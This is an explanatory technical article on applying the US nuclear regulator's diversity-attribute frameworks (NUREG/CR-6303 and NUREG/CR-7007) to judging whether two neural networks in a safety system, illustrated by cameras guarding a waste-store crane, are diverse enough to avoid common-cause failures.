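# Scoring the diversity of neural networks with the US nuclear regulator's attribute frameworks

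## Why reactor regulators ask for diversity in digital safety systems

In safety engineering, diversity means giving one protective job to two or more systems that differ enough that a single mistake is unlikely to defeat them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, generally asks for diversity where a shared software error could disable a safety function. National laboratories wrote two reports for the NRC on how to judge it. NUREG/CR-6303, from 1994, lists the ways two digital systems can differ. NUREG/CR-7007, from 2010, turns the list into a numerical score with a proposed pass mark. (NUREG is the NRC's label for its technical reports, and CR marks one by a contractor.) Both laboratories had chips, programs and engineering teams in mind, but engineers who want to back up one neural network with another now face much the same problem, so the nuclear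 lists are an obvious place to start.

### Protection systems and their shared failures

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when conditions become dangerous. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes it as an array of sensors, wires and relays that monitors the plant and triggers the rapid insertion of control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a trip, or scram. Related equipment starts emergency cooling and seals off the containment building.

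The system has several channels, each a complete path from a sensor to a signal for safety action. Having more parts than the job strictly needs is called redundancy. In one design the NRC describes, four separate channels monitor the plant, and any two can trip the reactor. If one channel fails, any two of the other three can still trip it. A false alarm from a single channel does not shut down the reactor, because a trip requires two. Staff can also test a channel while the reactor runs.

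Redundancy is very effective as long as failures are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the four channels fails to respond on one demand in a hundred, and that the system fails only when at least three channels fail together. With independent failures, the system fails on about four demands in a million (4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴). If the channels also share a defect that stops all four on one demand in a thousand, the system fails roughly 250 times as often, and adding a fifth or sixth identical channel would not help.

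A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more redundant parts from one shared cause. (Older documents usually call this a "common-mode failure", which strictly means that the parts also fail in the same way.) Such failures happened long before reactors had computers. In *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, Wyman and Johnson (1997) describe one at the Salem plant, where a spring was supposed to open each trip breaker when the voltage fell. Nobody had lubricated the pivots, and the spring was too weak to overcome the friction. Every breaker had the same mechanism, so none would trip on low voltage.

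Hardware parts tend to fail at different times because they vary a little in manufacture, sit in warmer or cooler cabinets and get more or less use. A shared weakness therefore usually shows up in one unit before the others. Wyman and Johnson explain that software lacks this variation, since each computer in a redundant set runs the same program on nearly the same inputs at nearly the same moment, so when one reaches a bug they all do. They add that quality control can make this worse by ensuring that every copy is exactly alike, including any flaw.

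Their example comes from the Turkey Point plant in Florida, where several redundant controllers managed the loading of the emergency generators. Each controller could run a self-test, which it was supposed to abandon if a real emergency signal arrived. A bug prevented that, and on one occasion all the units were in self-test when a demand came. Fortunately, the demand was itself part of a test.

The problem at Turkey Point required both a latent fault and a trigger, and the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007) describes common-cause failures in general the same way. The fault sits in every copy and does no harm until some condition triggers it in several copies at once. Testing removes many faults, but a digital system has far too many possible states to test them all. Muhlheim and Wood (2016), in *Technical Basis for Evaluating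 Software-Related Common-Cause Failures*, found that about 40% of operating US plants had reported potential or actual common-cause failures in digital systems important to safety. That figure includes both weaknesses found in time and actual failures, and Muhlheim and Wood judge that the safety-related systems have generally operated safely.

### Redundancy, independence and diversity

Redundancy, independence and diversity are easy to confuse, but the pumps of a boiling water reactor show the differences. Lochbaum (2016), in *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, describes what happens when the normal supply of cooling water fails. Several other pumps can take over, which is redundancy. Some of them normally draw water from a tank outside the reactor building and others from a pool inside it, so losing the tank does not cut off the pumps that use the pool. This is independence, which means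 that trouble in one part does not spread to another and that the parts do not rely on the same support. Diversity is a difference in how the pumps work. Two run on steam turbines and the others on electric motors, so a design flaw in the motors would not stop the turbine-driven pumps.

A plant could have the first two without the third. If four identical electric pumps are in separate rooms, with separate power and water, one bad bearing design can still stop them all. The same is true of an error in a program that runs as four copies in four cabinets. Designers of protection systems electrically isolate the redundant channels and keep them physically apart, as the NRC describes, but this doesn't protect against an error that every copy of the program contains.

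Diversity is not enough without independence. A steam pump and an electric pump that share one tank both run dry when it empties. In the 1994 report *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, Preckshot therefore assumes that diverse parts fail together unless they are also independent. Diversity supplements separation by guarding against causes of failure that nobody has identified in advance.

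### How the two reports came about

American regulators had worried about shared failures since at least 1969, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures, according to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024). The commission's 1971 design criteria now call for diversity in function, or in component design and operating principle, "to the extent practical". For hard-wired plants, this mostly meant measuring different physical quantities and responding to them in different ways.

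Regulators looked more closely at protection systems when designers proposed using computers in them. In the late 1970s Westinghouse submitted a standard reactor design, RESAR-414. Its protection system was to use digital processing and programmable equipment, and it combined reactor trip and emergency cooling actuation in one system. In its *Report on Westinghouse Electric Corporation Reference Safety Analysis Report, RESAR-414* (1978), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged the NRC staff to pay special attention to harmful interactions between the control, scram and emergency functions. The staff published their assessment in March 1979 as NUREG-0493. They assumed that common-cause failures happened and asked whether the plant's lines of defence were separate and diverse enough to keep the consequences acceptable, because a list of every possible failure would be endless.

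In a 1979 letter from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the reviewer S. J. Ditto questioned the staff's claim that neutron flux and the rise in coolant temperature measure overpower independently. Ditto wrote that this depends on how technicians calibrate the neutron channels, and called diversity "sometimes fictional". Two instruments can rely on different physics and still share an error from the procedure used to calibrate them both. This objection also matters for neural networks.

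Between 1991 and 1993 analysts applied the 1979 method to four more vendors' designs. Meanwhile the NRC staff drafted a general policy, and in July 1993 the Commission approved a modified version of it. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* gives its four points:

1. An applicant must assess the defence in depth and diversity of its proposed control system. (Defence in depth means successive barriers, all of which must fail before anyone comes to harm.)
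2. For each event in the plant's accident analysis, the applicant must work through each postulated common-cause failure and demonstrate adequate diversity.
3. Where such a failure could disable a safety function, a diverse means must perform the same function or a different one, with a documented basis for thinking that the same failure is unlikely to reach it.
4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers and diverse from them.

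The Commission also relaxed its requirements by treating these failures as beyond the events a plant must strictly be designed for, so applicants could analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones. The third point also allows a system below safety grade to serve as the backup if its quality is good enough.

None of this told an applicant how to recognise a diverse means. Preckshot's December 1994 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory rewrote NUREG-0493 for that purpose. The analyst divides the system into blocks, compares them, and looks for places where nothing would respond to a common-cause failure. The comparison covers six diversity attributes: design, equipment, function, human, signal and software. Under each attribute, Preckshot lists specific differences in decreasing order of effect. A non-digital system easily counts as diverse from a digital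 one. Two digital systems need a combination of differences to count as diverse, and the analyst must write down why that combination is enough.

That last judgement was always the weak point. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) endorsed the NRC's general position but doubted that different languages, design teams or vendors would be effective protection when both programs compute the same function. In one of its examples, a group of users gave five mathematics packages the same integral, and four returned −4/3 when the correct answer was 4/3. Those four would have done well on a diversity checklist, since separate groups had written them in different programming languages and even in different countries. The committee concluded that there seemed to be no generally applicable way to evaluate the diversity of two programs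 that compute the same function.

When licensees began replacing analogue safety systems with digital ones, they could choose from many combinations of the differences on Preckshot's list, but no document specified which combinations the regulator would accept. According to the 2010 NRC report, licensees typically relied on human diversity, meaning different companies, managers, designers or testers, because it carried the least regulatory uncertainty. This was an odd choice, because Preckshot had called human diversity the hardest of the six attributes to assess.

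So the NRC asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory how much diversity is enough once an analysis has shown that a system needs it. The Oak Ridge team surveyed existing practice in aerospace, aviation, chemical plants and railways, and at nine nuclear sites outside the United States, and drew up three baseline strategies. The first pairs fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital. The second pairs different approaches within digital technology, such as a general-purpose processor and a programmable logic chip. The third relies only on different processor designs. An appendix provides a worksheet that weights the differences between two systems and adds them into a score. The team conceded that nobody could yet measure the effect of diversity, so the score rests on expert judgement and on what other designers had done. The NRC's present guidance warns reviewers against using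 the score as the sole basis for accepting a design.

### What changes with a neural network

A neural network computes its result through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes the results to the next layer. A network that inspects pipe welds, for example, might take in the brightness of each point in a photograph and output "crack" or "no crack". Engineers choose the network's architecture, which is the number, type and arrangement of its layers, but not its weights, of which there may be millions.

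Training sets the weights. In the simplest case they begin at random values, and the network is useless. A training program runs the network on a photograph from the training data and compares the output with the label, the answer a person attached to that photograph. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions the outputs mostly match the labels. A different set of random starting values, with everything else the same, usually leads to somewhat different weights and mistakes.

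Many teams start with pretrained weights, which someone else produced by training on a large general collection of images, and continue the training on their own photographs. Some also take their labels from an existing network, called the teacher model, instead of from people. The data, labels, pretrained weights and teacher models used to produce a network make up its training provenance.

Suppose the training photographs showed only clean welds, and the trained network misses a crack under rust. A programmer who checks the code will probably find nothing to correct, because every multiplication ran as written. The fault is in the weights, which the network learned from photographs with no rusty cracks. In other cases, the labels were wrong or the picture was too poor for anyone to judge. Networks can also have ordinary bugs, for instance in the code that loads the images, but most wrong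 outputs don't come from coding errors.

The old account of common-cause failure still fits. The gap in the photographs leaves a latent fault, and the rusty weld triggers it. But the fault now comes from the training data. A second network could come from another company, use another architecture and run on another make of chip, yet be trained on the same photographs. The pair would get credit on the nuclear lists for different equipment, designers and logic, but both networks might well miss the same crack. Ditto's complaint about calibration applies almost word for word.

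Both reports are about circuits, processors and programs that people designed, and neither deals with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. But Preckshot recommended the 1994 analysis for "new-technology safety systems whose reliability properties are imperfectly known", and a neural network fits that description. Whether a list made for chips, programs and teams can also be used to grade the difference between two networks depends on what each entry would mean for networks, and on whether networks that differ on that entry fail on different inputs.

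## Dividing the system into blocks and choosing what to compare

In Preckshot's 1994 method, the analyst first draws the system as a set of blocks and treats each one as a black box. A block is the smallest part of the system for which the analyst can credibly assume that internal failures, including software errors, will not spread to other equipment. Typical blocks are a computer, a local network or an industrial controller. A block can be hardware alone but never software alone, because a bug in one small routine can corrupt everything else on the same machine.

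### From a drawing to a list of weak points

Fourteen numbered guidelines govern the analysis. Under Guideline 1, the analyst draws the boundaries between blocks by looking for paths along which a failure could spread. Physical paths are fairly well understood. Physical faults stay within a piece of equipment if it stands apart from its neighbours, has its own power supply, and is electrically isolated and shielded. A rack of circuit cards with one power supply and a common set of connections therefore counts as one block, however many processors it holds.

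Logical paths are harder to rule out. One computer can upset another by sending data that the other isn't ready for, or by failing to send data that the other is waiting for. Preckshot gives these criteria for logical containment:

- A software fault in one module physically cannot make the other module fail.
- The two modules do not share memory.
- Messages go one way only, with no exchange of acknowledgements.
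- The software keeps working whatever goes wrong on the network that connects it to other machines.
- The software checks the format and value of all data from other systems before using them.

Two programs on one computer rarely qualify as separate blocks. If a vendor relies on the operating system to keep them apart, the separation is only as reliable as the operating system.

After drawing the blocks, the analyst decides which of them are identical. Under Guideline 7, blocks are identical if the likelihood of a common-cause failure affecting them together is "not acceptably low", so even blocks that look quite different can count as identical. The guideline sets no figure for "acceptably low", but two worked examples, one for each main type of American reactor, show how analysts have applied it. They classed subsystems as identical if they had the same function, the same hardware and similar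 inputs, and as diverse if they measured different quantities and combined them by different logic. The diverse classification assumes that the subsystems' programs will also differ in timing and processing.

The analyst then assumes that all the blocks in an identical set fail at once, in every redundant part of the system, and that their outputs take the most harmful credible values. For software, those values may be unrelated to the inputs. The analyst does not rely on safety devices inside the block to catch the failure. A watchdog timer, which is meant to detect a stalled computer, is assumed to miss it, and self-diagnosis is assumed to detect only the malfunctions its designers expected. Under Guideline 8, the analyst assumes that the blocks downstream respond correctly to whatever wrong signals reach them. If a failure could also spread upstream, the block boundaries are wrong, and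 the analyst merges the blocks concerned.

This has to be done for each identical set and for each event in the plant's accident analysis, which may cover 20 or 30 events. Preckshot recommends one chart per event, with a column for every sensor or block that might fail. The upper half of each column shows which measurements the failure removes. The lower half shows which protective actions still start and what triggers them, with a zero for any action that nothing triggers. In the sample chart for a pressurized water reactor, the reactor can lose one group of trip computers and still trip on a high water level in the steam generator or on high neutron flux. If it loses the subsystem that issues the final trip command, the column has a zero for automatic trip, and only the operators can shut the reactor down.

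A zero is a vulnerability only if the remaining actions are not enough to handle the event. For disturbances that a plant expects during its life, the radiation dose must stay below a tenth of the regulatory limit and the reactor's cooling circuit must remain intact. For accidents, the full limit applies, and the containment must hold as well. The analyst documents each vulnerability and either the correction or the reason for not making one.

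Preckshot sorts the failures that this procedure should find into three types. In a type 1 failure, the instruments cause a disturbance and also block the response to it. For example, if the control system and the trip system share a sensor, a false reading can make the control system push the reactor the wrong way while the trip system, receiving the same reading, does nothing. A type 2 failure causes no disturbance and stays hidden until an event requires protection, like the self-test bug at Turkey Point. In a type 3 failure, the sensors that should detect an event give strange readings, perhaps because the accident has changed how they respond. Nobody can predict type 3 failures in detail, so the remedy is another way of detecting the event.

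### The six attributes and the rule for combining them

To judge whether two blocks are diverse, the analyst works through the ranked criteria under each of the six attributes. Preckshot does not rank the attributes themselves.

| Attribute | Criteria, from greatest effect to least |
|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital; different approaches within one technology; different arrangement and connection of components |
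| Equipment | Different manufacturers and fundamentally different designs; same manufacturer but fundamentally different designs; different manufacturers making the same design; different versions of one design |
| Function | Different underlying mechanism, such as control rods and dissolved boron; different purpose, control logic or means of actuation; different response time |
| Human | Different companies; different management teams in one company; different designers, engineers or programmers; different testers, installers or certifiers |
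| Signal | Different quantities sensed by different physical effects; different quantities sensed by the same effect; the same quantity sensed by a separate set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different program architecture, algorithms and logic; steps that run in another order or at other times; a different operating system; a different programming language |

For computers, Preckshot adds four details under equipment: the processor's architecture, its version, the circuit boards and the bus connecting them. Using a different processor architecture adds diversity very effectively because it forces developers to use different compilers and other supporting programs. A different manufacturer's name may add little diversity, since two suppliers can relabel and sell the same circuit board. Programming language ranks last under software because modern languages offer much the same features.

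The attributes overlap, as the example of the compilers shows, so the analyst cannot simply count differences. Preckshot's rule for combining them is in prose. Two digital systems on different computers from different manufacturers count as diverse if they also have some difference in software, or else some difference in both function and signal. If the same developer builds both systems on similar equipment, they would probably need different software plus a difference in either function or signal. (The NRC's 2010 report later expanded the list to seven attributes.)

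The rule has no threshold for "some difference", and it comes with a warning that the same program may run on two different makes of computer.

### Two networks watching a crane

Suppose a remotely operated crane moves containers around a radioactive waste store. Two computers monitor the floor, each with its own camera and its own neural network, and either can cut the crane's power if its network detects a person. The event to analyse is a worker walking into the crane's path. The worst credible output is "clear", delivered on time and with high confidence. Many networks attach a confidence score to each answer, but the analyst can't count on either a low score or a watchdog timer to reveal this failure.

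If the analyst treats the two computers as diverse blocks, they fail one at a time, and the working one stops the crane. If the analyst treats them as identical, they fail together, and the worker's safety depends on something else, such as a light beam across the doorway.

Independence has to come first, because Preckshot's rule that diversity cannot stand in for it applies to neural networks as well as to pumps. If both computers took their pictures from one camera, a dirty lens would spoil the input to both, and no difference between the networks would help. Likewise, a fault in a shared graphics processor could disable both networks.

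All three failure types can occur in the store. If the crane also uses one of the networks to steer, a single error could send it towards the worker and suppress the alarm, which is type 1. If the training photographs contained nobody crouching, the gap is a type 2 failure that stays hidden until somebody crouches. If the crane drops a container and raises a cloud of dust, the dust may block both cameras' view of the worker, which is type 3. A pressure mat on the floor would be a better defence against dust than a second camera network, however different that network's software.

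Designers can save computing time by letting two networks share a feature extractor, the early layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its edges, textures and shapes. Each network then has its own small set of final layers, called a head, which uses that list. If everything runs on one computer, Guideline 1 makes it one block. But a designer could put the extractor on its own computer and send the numbers over one-way links to two others, one for each head. The drawing would then show three blocks, and the two heads might even be diverse.

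Suppose the extractor turns a picture of a crouching worker into the numbers it normally produces for a sack. The numbers have the right format and lie in the right range, so they pass the input checks, which exist to stop the receiving program from failing on bad data. Under Guideline 8, both heads then work perfectly and report "clear". This one failure makes both heads miss the worker, whether the analyst draws one block or three.

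Each computer could instead run a complete network, with both networks trained from the same pretrained weights. No signal passes between the computers, so Guideline 1 gives two blocks, and Guideline 7 determines whether they are identical. Some developers freeze the pretrained layers and train only the heads. The blocks are then identical because each computer runs an exact copy of the same extractor, including its faults, just as the channels of an ordinary digital system run copies of one program.

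The case for diversity is stronger if training has adjusted every weight, because the two sets of weights differ throughout and the extra training may have removed some of the inherited faults. But Preckshot requires a documented basis for any claim of diversity, and a difference in weights is a weak one, because small changes to every weight can leave a network's mistakes largely unchanged. Until someone shows which faults survive, the analyst should count these blocks as identical too.

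A pair that shares only a training set is harder to judge. Suppose two companies design different networks, start them from different random weights, and run them on different makes of computer, but train both on the same photographs of the store. The networks are clearly two blocks. By the prose rule they are also diverse, since they have different equipment from different manufacturers, and their architectures plausibly count as different algorithms. One could also argue for their diversity on the grounds that different starting weights alone usually change some of the mistakes.

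The case for calling the two networks identical rests on the wording of Guideline 7, which concerns the likelihood of failing together. If nobody photographed a crouching worker for the training data, both networks have the same gap. They fail this test if they miss the same person too often, even if they disagree on other pictures. However, under the guideline the analyst looks for evidence in the attribute list, which has no entry for training data.

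On balance, the pair should count as two identical blocks until someone has measured how often they fail together. This may be too harsh, and evidence on networks with shared data could overturn it. But the analysis is meant to find possible weaknesses and leave decisions about fixing them until later, so Preckshot recommends including a failure when in doubt.

### A common origin without a path

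A shared training set fits awkwardly with the definition of a block. Block boundaries depend on how a failure could spread while the system is running, but here nothing spreads, because the fault entered both networks during training, months before anyone installed them. The training photographs may be on an office disk with no connection to the store.

It makes more sense to keep the definition of a block unchanged and deal with common origins under Guideline 7, as the 1994 method already does for copies of a program. If the definition were stretched so that a common origin counted as a path, the two networks would merge into one block, but so would four cabinets running copies of one program. The analyst could then no longer distinguish the failure of one cabinet from the failure of all four. The training set could not become a block of its own either, because a block is a physical part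 of the system under analysis.

An engineer can easily find the common origin of copied programs by comparing the files and seeing that they match. But two networks trained on the same photographs may not have a single weight in common. Inspecting the networks won't reveal what they share, so the analyst needs records of how the developers made them.

A second drawing could supply this by showing what went into training each network. Each shared item, such as a set of labels or a teacher model, would get its own column in the chart, and the analyst would assume that every network made from it fails together. But many networks share something if traced back far enough, perhaps a public collection of images, and a rule that rejected every such pair would be useless. The analyst would need evidence about which shared items produce coincident failures.

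The argument changes if the networks keep learning in service. If both update themselves from a common store of new pictures, one bad batch can impair both while the crane is working. The shared store is then a path between them in the ordinary sense, so Guideline 1 applies. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the British nuclear regulator, mostly excludes such systems because an assessor would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases.

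### Does the 1994 report cover learned components?

Preckshot's section 1.2 recommends the analysis for any computer-based safety system and for new technology whose reliability is "imperfectly known". A neural network in a trip system normally runs on a computer, so it meets the first criterion. The second would matter more for something like an analogue chip with the weights built into its circuits, which has no program in the usual sense.

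The description "imperfectly known" fits neural networks and, if anything, understates the problem. A developer can report a network's error rate on 100,000 labelled photographs, a figure many conventional programs lack, but that rate applies only to pictures like those in the test. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC, states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. It adds that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety. Adelard notes that developers also generally have no full specification of how an AI system should behave, which limits what a test can establish.

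The words "safety systems" narrow the scope further. Section 1.2 does not directly call for the analysis when a network only advises an engineer, and many proposed uses of AI in nuclear plants are in inspection, maintenance and monitoring. For condition monitoring, which tracks the health of equipment, the NRC described a graded approach in May 2026. Under that approach, the amount of scrutiny also depends on whether the technology is proven or novel, along with the equipment's importance to safety, what the monitoring does, and what happens if it fails.

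### What nuclear regulators have said about AI

The CNSC, ONR and NRC paper addresses redundancy most directly. The three regulators expect diversity, redundancy, separation and segregation to still apply to AI, so that safety never depends wholly on one element. They also warn of common-cause failure where several reactor sites use the same AI system. That risk is beyond the scope of Preckshot's procedure, which examines one plant's design at a time. The paper sets no requirements or guidance and contains no test of whether two AI systems are diverse.

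Its practical advice is mostly to pair the AI with something simpler. Where a failure could seriously affect safety and people have no time to check the output, either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must compensate for its failure. Conventional systems can also limit the AI's outputs to a safe range. In Preckshot's terms, this means preferring different technologies, the top criterion under design. In the waste store, that means choosing the light beam over a second network.

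The NRC has also had a contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, look for gaps in its regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting the regulations. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that 71 guides had potential gaps, which the institute sorted into eight categories. Lamb's NRC memo, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the categories, which include implied manual actions, special computations, periodic testing and software. None is named for diversity or common-cause failure.

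The study comes closest in its advice on fail-safe design, which says a system should detect anomalous outputs and inputs very unlike its training data, and stop errors from propagating. Stopping propagation is containment in the sense of Guideline 1. Detecting unfamiliar inputs could also expose some gaps in a shared training set, but only if the detector flags the missing case as unusual, which it might not do for a crouching worker in grey overalls.

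An NRC working group has since considered how to fill the gaps. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the group preferred new guidance documents, ranging from an internal desk guide to a general regulatory guide for AI. Its least preferred options included new rulemaking, relying on industry consensus standards, and making no changes.

The NRC and two national laboratories also rehearsed a review. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock application for software that diagnoses faults in a sodium purification system. The evaluators judged the software on performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. They asked how the developers had divided the data between training and testing, and what happened when they removed a faulty sensor. Because the criteria apply to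 one AI system at a time, they would reveal a good deal about each of the crane's networks but very little about the two together. Vilim and colleagues stress, however, that the most accurate model may not make the safest system.

In Britain, Adelard likewise recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. ONR (2026) then reported on a seven-month project with industry that examined two uses of computer vision. The project found that the existing British framework is well suited to AI because it sets safety outcomes and leaves the methods open, though the findings are not a formal regulatory position. Participants in an international exercise on real-time plant monitoring were more cautious. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), they saw considerable value in AI but still found it hard to justify technically. They also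 concluded that being able to explain the AI's output is not enough for uses with higher safety consequences.

According to its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, following an executive order of September 29, 2026. The new term covers the same technologies, including small networks like the two that monitor the crane, so searches for later American guidance may need to include it.

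## Design, equipment and software: network architecture, chips and frameworks

The crane's two networks could have different layers, run on different chips or use different software. An engineer can confirm all of this from the specifications, and the 2010 report gives credit for it under four attributes: design, equipment manufacturer, logic processing equipment and logic. (Equipment manufacturer and logic processing equipment replace Preckshot's single equipment attribute. Logic is the new name for software, so that it also covers circuits that run no program.)

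A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, so its early layers respond to one small area at a time. A transformer cuts the picture into patches and updates each patch using information from all the others, a step called attention. Networks usually run on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once, most commonly graphics processors. Developers build and run networks with a framework, a large software library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and a compiler turns the framework's description of the network into instructions for the chip.

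The table matches each criterion to its nearest equivalent for two networks. The last column assumes that the pair has no other difference.

| Criterion and its nuclear meaning | Nearest equivalent for two networks | Shared failure it can stop | Shared failure it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: different technologies, such as analogue and digital | A network and a light beam wired to a relay | A gap in the training data | Loss of a power supply that both use |
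| Design: different approaches within a technology, such as AC and DC instruments | A network and a hand-written image program | A gap in the training data | A dirty lens on a shared camera |
| Design: different arrangement and connection of components | A convolutional network and a transformer | A mistake peculiar to one way of processing pictures | A case missing from the shared training photographs |
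| Manufacturer: different makers, fundamentally different designs | Two companies' accelerators, designed separately | A design error in one chip | An error in the copied weights |
| Manufacturer: same maker, fundamentally different designs | One company's graphics processor and its general-purpose processor | A design error in one chip | A bug in a library the company supplies for both |
| Manufacturer: different makers, same design | Two companies' cards with the same chip | A bad batch of cards | A design error in the chip |
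| Manufacturer: different versions of one design | An early and a late revision of one card | A defect that the revision removed | A defect that it left in place |
| Processing: different processor architectures | A graphics processor and a programmable logic chip | A faulty multiplication circuit | An error in the copied weights |
| Processing: different versions of one architecture | Two generations of graphics processor | An error new to one generation | An error inherited from an older one |
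| Processing: different circuit boards | A plug-in card and a chip inside the camera | A voltage or memory fault on one board | A design error in a chip that both boards carry |
| Processing: different buses or data flow | Different routes from memory to the processor | Data corrupted on one type of link | A weights file that was wrong before loading |
| Logic: different algorithms and program architecture | Different network architectures again, or different methods of computing the same layer | A coding error in one method | The same wrong rule learned from the same data |
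| Logic: different timing or order of execution | Sums done in a different order, or pictures processed singly and in batches | A timing fault or a build-up of rounding errors | A confident wrong answer |
| Logic: different operating systems | Different frameworks, compilers and drivers | A compiler bug | A bug in a low-level library that both frameworks call |
| Logic: different programming languages | Different file or number formats for the weights | A conversion error or an overflow | An error in the original weights |

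### Faults in the machinery

Chips sometimes make arithmetic errors. In the best-known case, users found in 1994 that Intel's Pentium processor divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Every chip with the flaw gave the same wrong answer, so the results from a redundant set of them would have matched. Comparing those results with the output of a processor of another design would have exposed the error.

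Other hardware faults affect one chip at a time. One example is silent data corruption, in which a chip stores or computes a wrong value without reporting an error. The damage depends on which bit is wrong. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last bit changes it by less than one ten-millionth. The first error would probably ruin the network's answer on every picture, and nobody would notice the second.

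An identical second computer is usually enough to catch a random fault of this kind, because the same bit is unlikely to flip in both machines at once. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) paired small networks that read handwritten digits. They did not pair a network with its own copy, because they expected copies to disagree only through random hardware upsets. They had already shown one image to the same network 10,000 times and got the same result every time. Different chips are therefore useful mainly against design errors and defects affecting a whole production batch.

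Compilers and frameworks are more like the Pentium. A compiler may merge several steps or rearrange a sum to speed up a network, and if it introduces a bug in doing so, the bug reaches every computer that uses the compiler. A second compiler would probably not have the same bug. But Preckshot warned that two quite different safety programs can fail together through an operating system that both use, and frameworks carry the same risk. PyTorch and TensorFlow, for example, can both use a library from the chip's maker for multiplication. Before giving credit for two frameworks, an analyst should check what software they share, down to the driver.

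Chips that work correctly can also give slightly different results, because computers round. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, whole numbers just above 2,048 are two apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again under the usual rounding rule, so adding 1 twice has no effect. Adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 2,050. Accelerators split up long sums differently, so they get slightly different totals. The same format has no finite value above 65,504, so a network whose intermediate results go higher can fail in 16 bits but work in 32.

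### The same weights on a different machine

None of these precautions helps if the network learned the wrong thing. Preckshot cautioned that two types of computer may run the same program, as happens when a weights file is copied. The chip and the framework only do the arithmetic, while the weights determine which pictures count as a person. If one crane computer loads the file through PyTorch on a graphics processor and the other loads it through TensorFlow on a programmable logic chip, both use the same learned function despite their different equipment and software.

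Suppose, with invented figures, that the network gives a picture of a crouching worker a score of 2.1 for "person" and 8.3 for "clear". Rounding on the second machine might change 8.3 to 8.3004, but the answer would still be "clear". Rounding can change the answer only when the top two scores are almost equal. Exact ties, at least, seem rare in a well-trained network. Doran and Reif looked for them in three convolutional networks trained on 60,000 digits and found none in 10,000 test images. With only 1,000 training images, between three and eight test images produced a tie.

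A much coarser number format makes a bigger difference. Doran and Reif's convolutional network with one-bit weights and one-bit signals between layers misread 42 of the 10,000 test images. A version with two bits for each misread 39, and both gave the same wrong digit on 24 images. But each version had its own trained weights, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of converting one trained network to another format.

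Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, tested networks that were close to copies of each other. They took networks pretrained on large image collections, froze the weights, and trained new final layers to outline polyps, tumours and other structures in medical images. Each outline got a Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the reference outline to 1 for a perfect match. They calculated how closely two networks' scores rose and fell together from image to image. For networks with the same frozen weights but separately trained final layers, the average correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 on all five tasks, so the new layers had hardly changed which images were difficult. Moving a copy of a network to another chip changes the network even less, because the final layers also stay the same.

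Two suppliers could also sell the same public weights under different names, as in Preckshot's example of relabelled circuit boards. PyTorch and TensorFlow store the same numbers differently, so a simple comparison of the files might miss the duplication, and the engineer has to compare the weights themselves.

### Do different architectures miss the same cases?

A second architecture at least produces a second set of weights. Doran and Reif compared their convolutional networks with fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The fully connected networks misread 151 to 160 of the 10,000 images, and the convolutional ones misread 39 to 49. Pairs with one network of each type gave the same wrong digit on 17 to 25 images. If their errors were independent, both networks would misread the same image less than once on average.

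A system that accepted an answer only when both networks agreed would therefore make about half as many undetected errors as the convolutional network alone, but it would give no answer for about 1.5% of the images. The difference in architecture may explain little of this reduction. The one-bit convolutional network made 42 errors. Its fully connected partners repeated 17 and 19 of them, and its convolutional partners in other number formats repeated 21 and 24.

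In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a project on self-driving vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommended different architectures, training sets and development platforms. They based this mainly on experience with conventional software, where adding a diverse program had cut the probability of failure by a factor of ten to a hundred on average. That reduction is useful but usually much smaller than independent failures would give. They told designers not to assume that learned components fail independently either.

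Their results also bear on credit for different versions. They retrained a network that detects attacks on computer systems, using twice as much data, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But of the 170,603 test cases, the new version got 784 wrong that the old version had got right. Judging by the rounded accuracies, the new version made about 1,700 errors in all, so the old version had made a little over half of them too. Keeping the old network as a backup would give some protection, but not much against the errors that remained after retraining.

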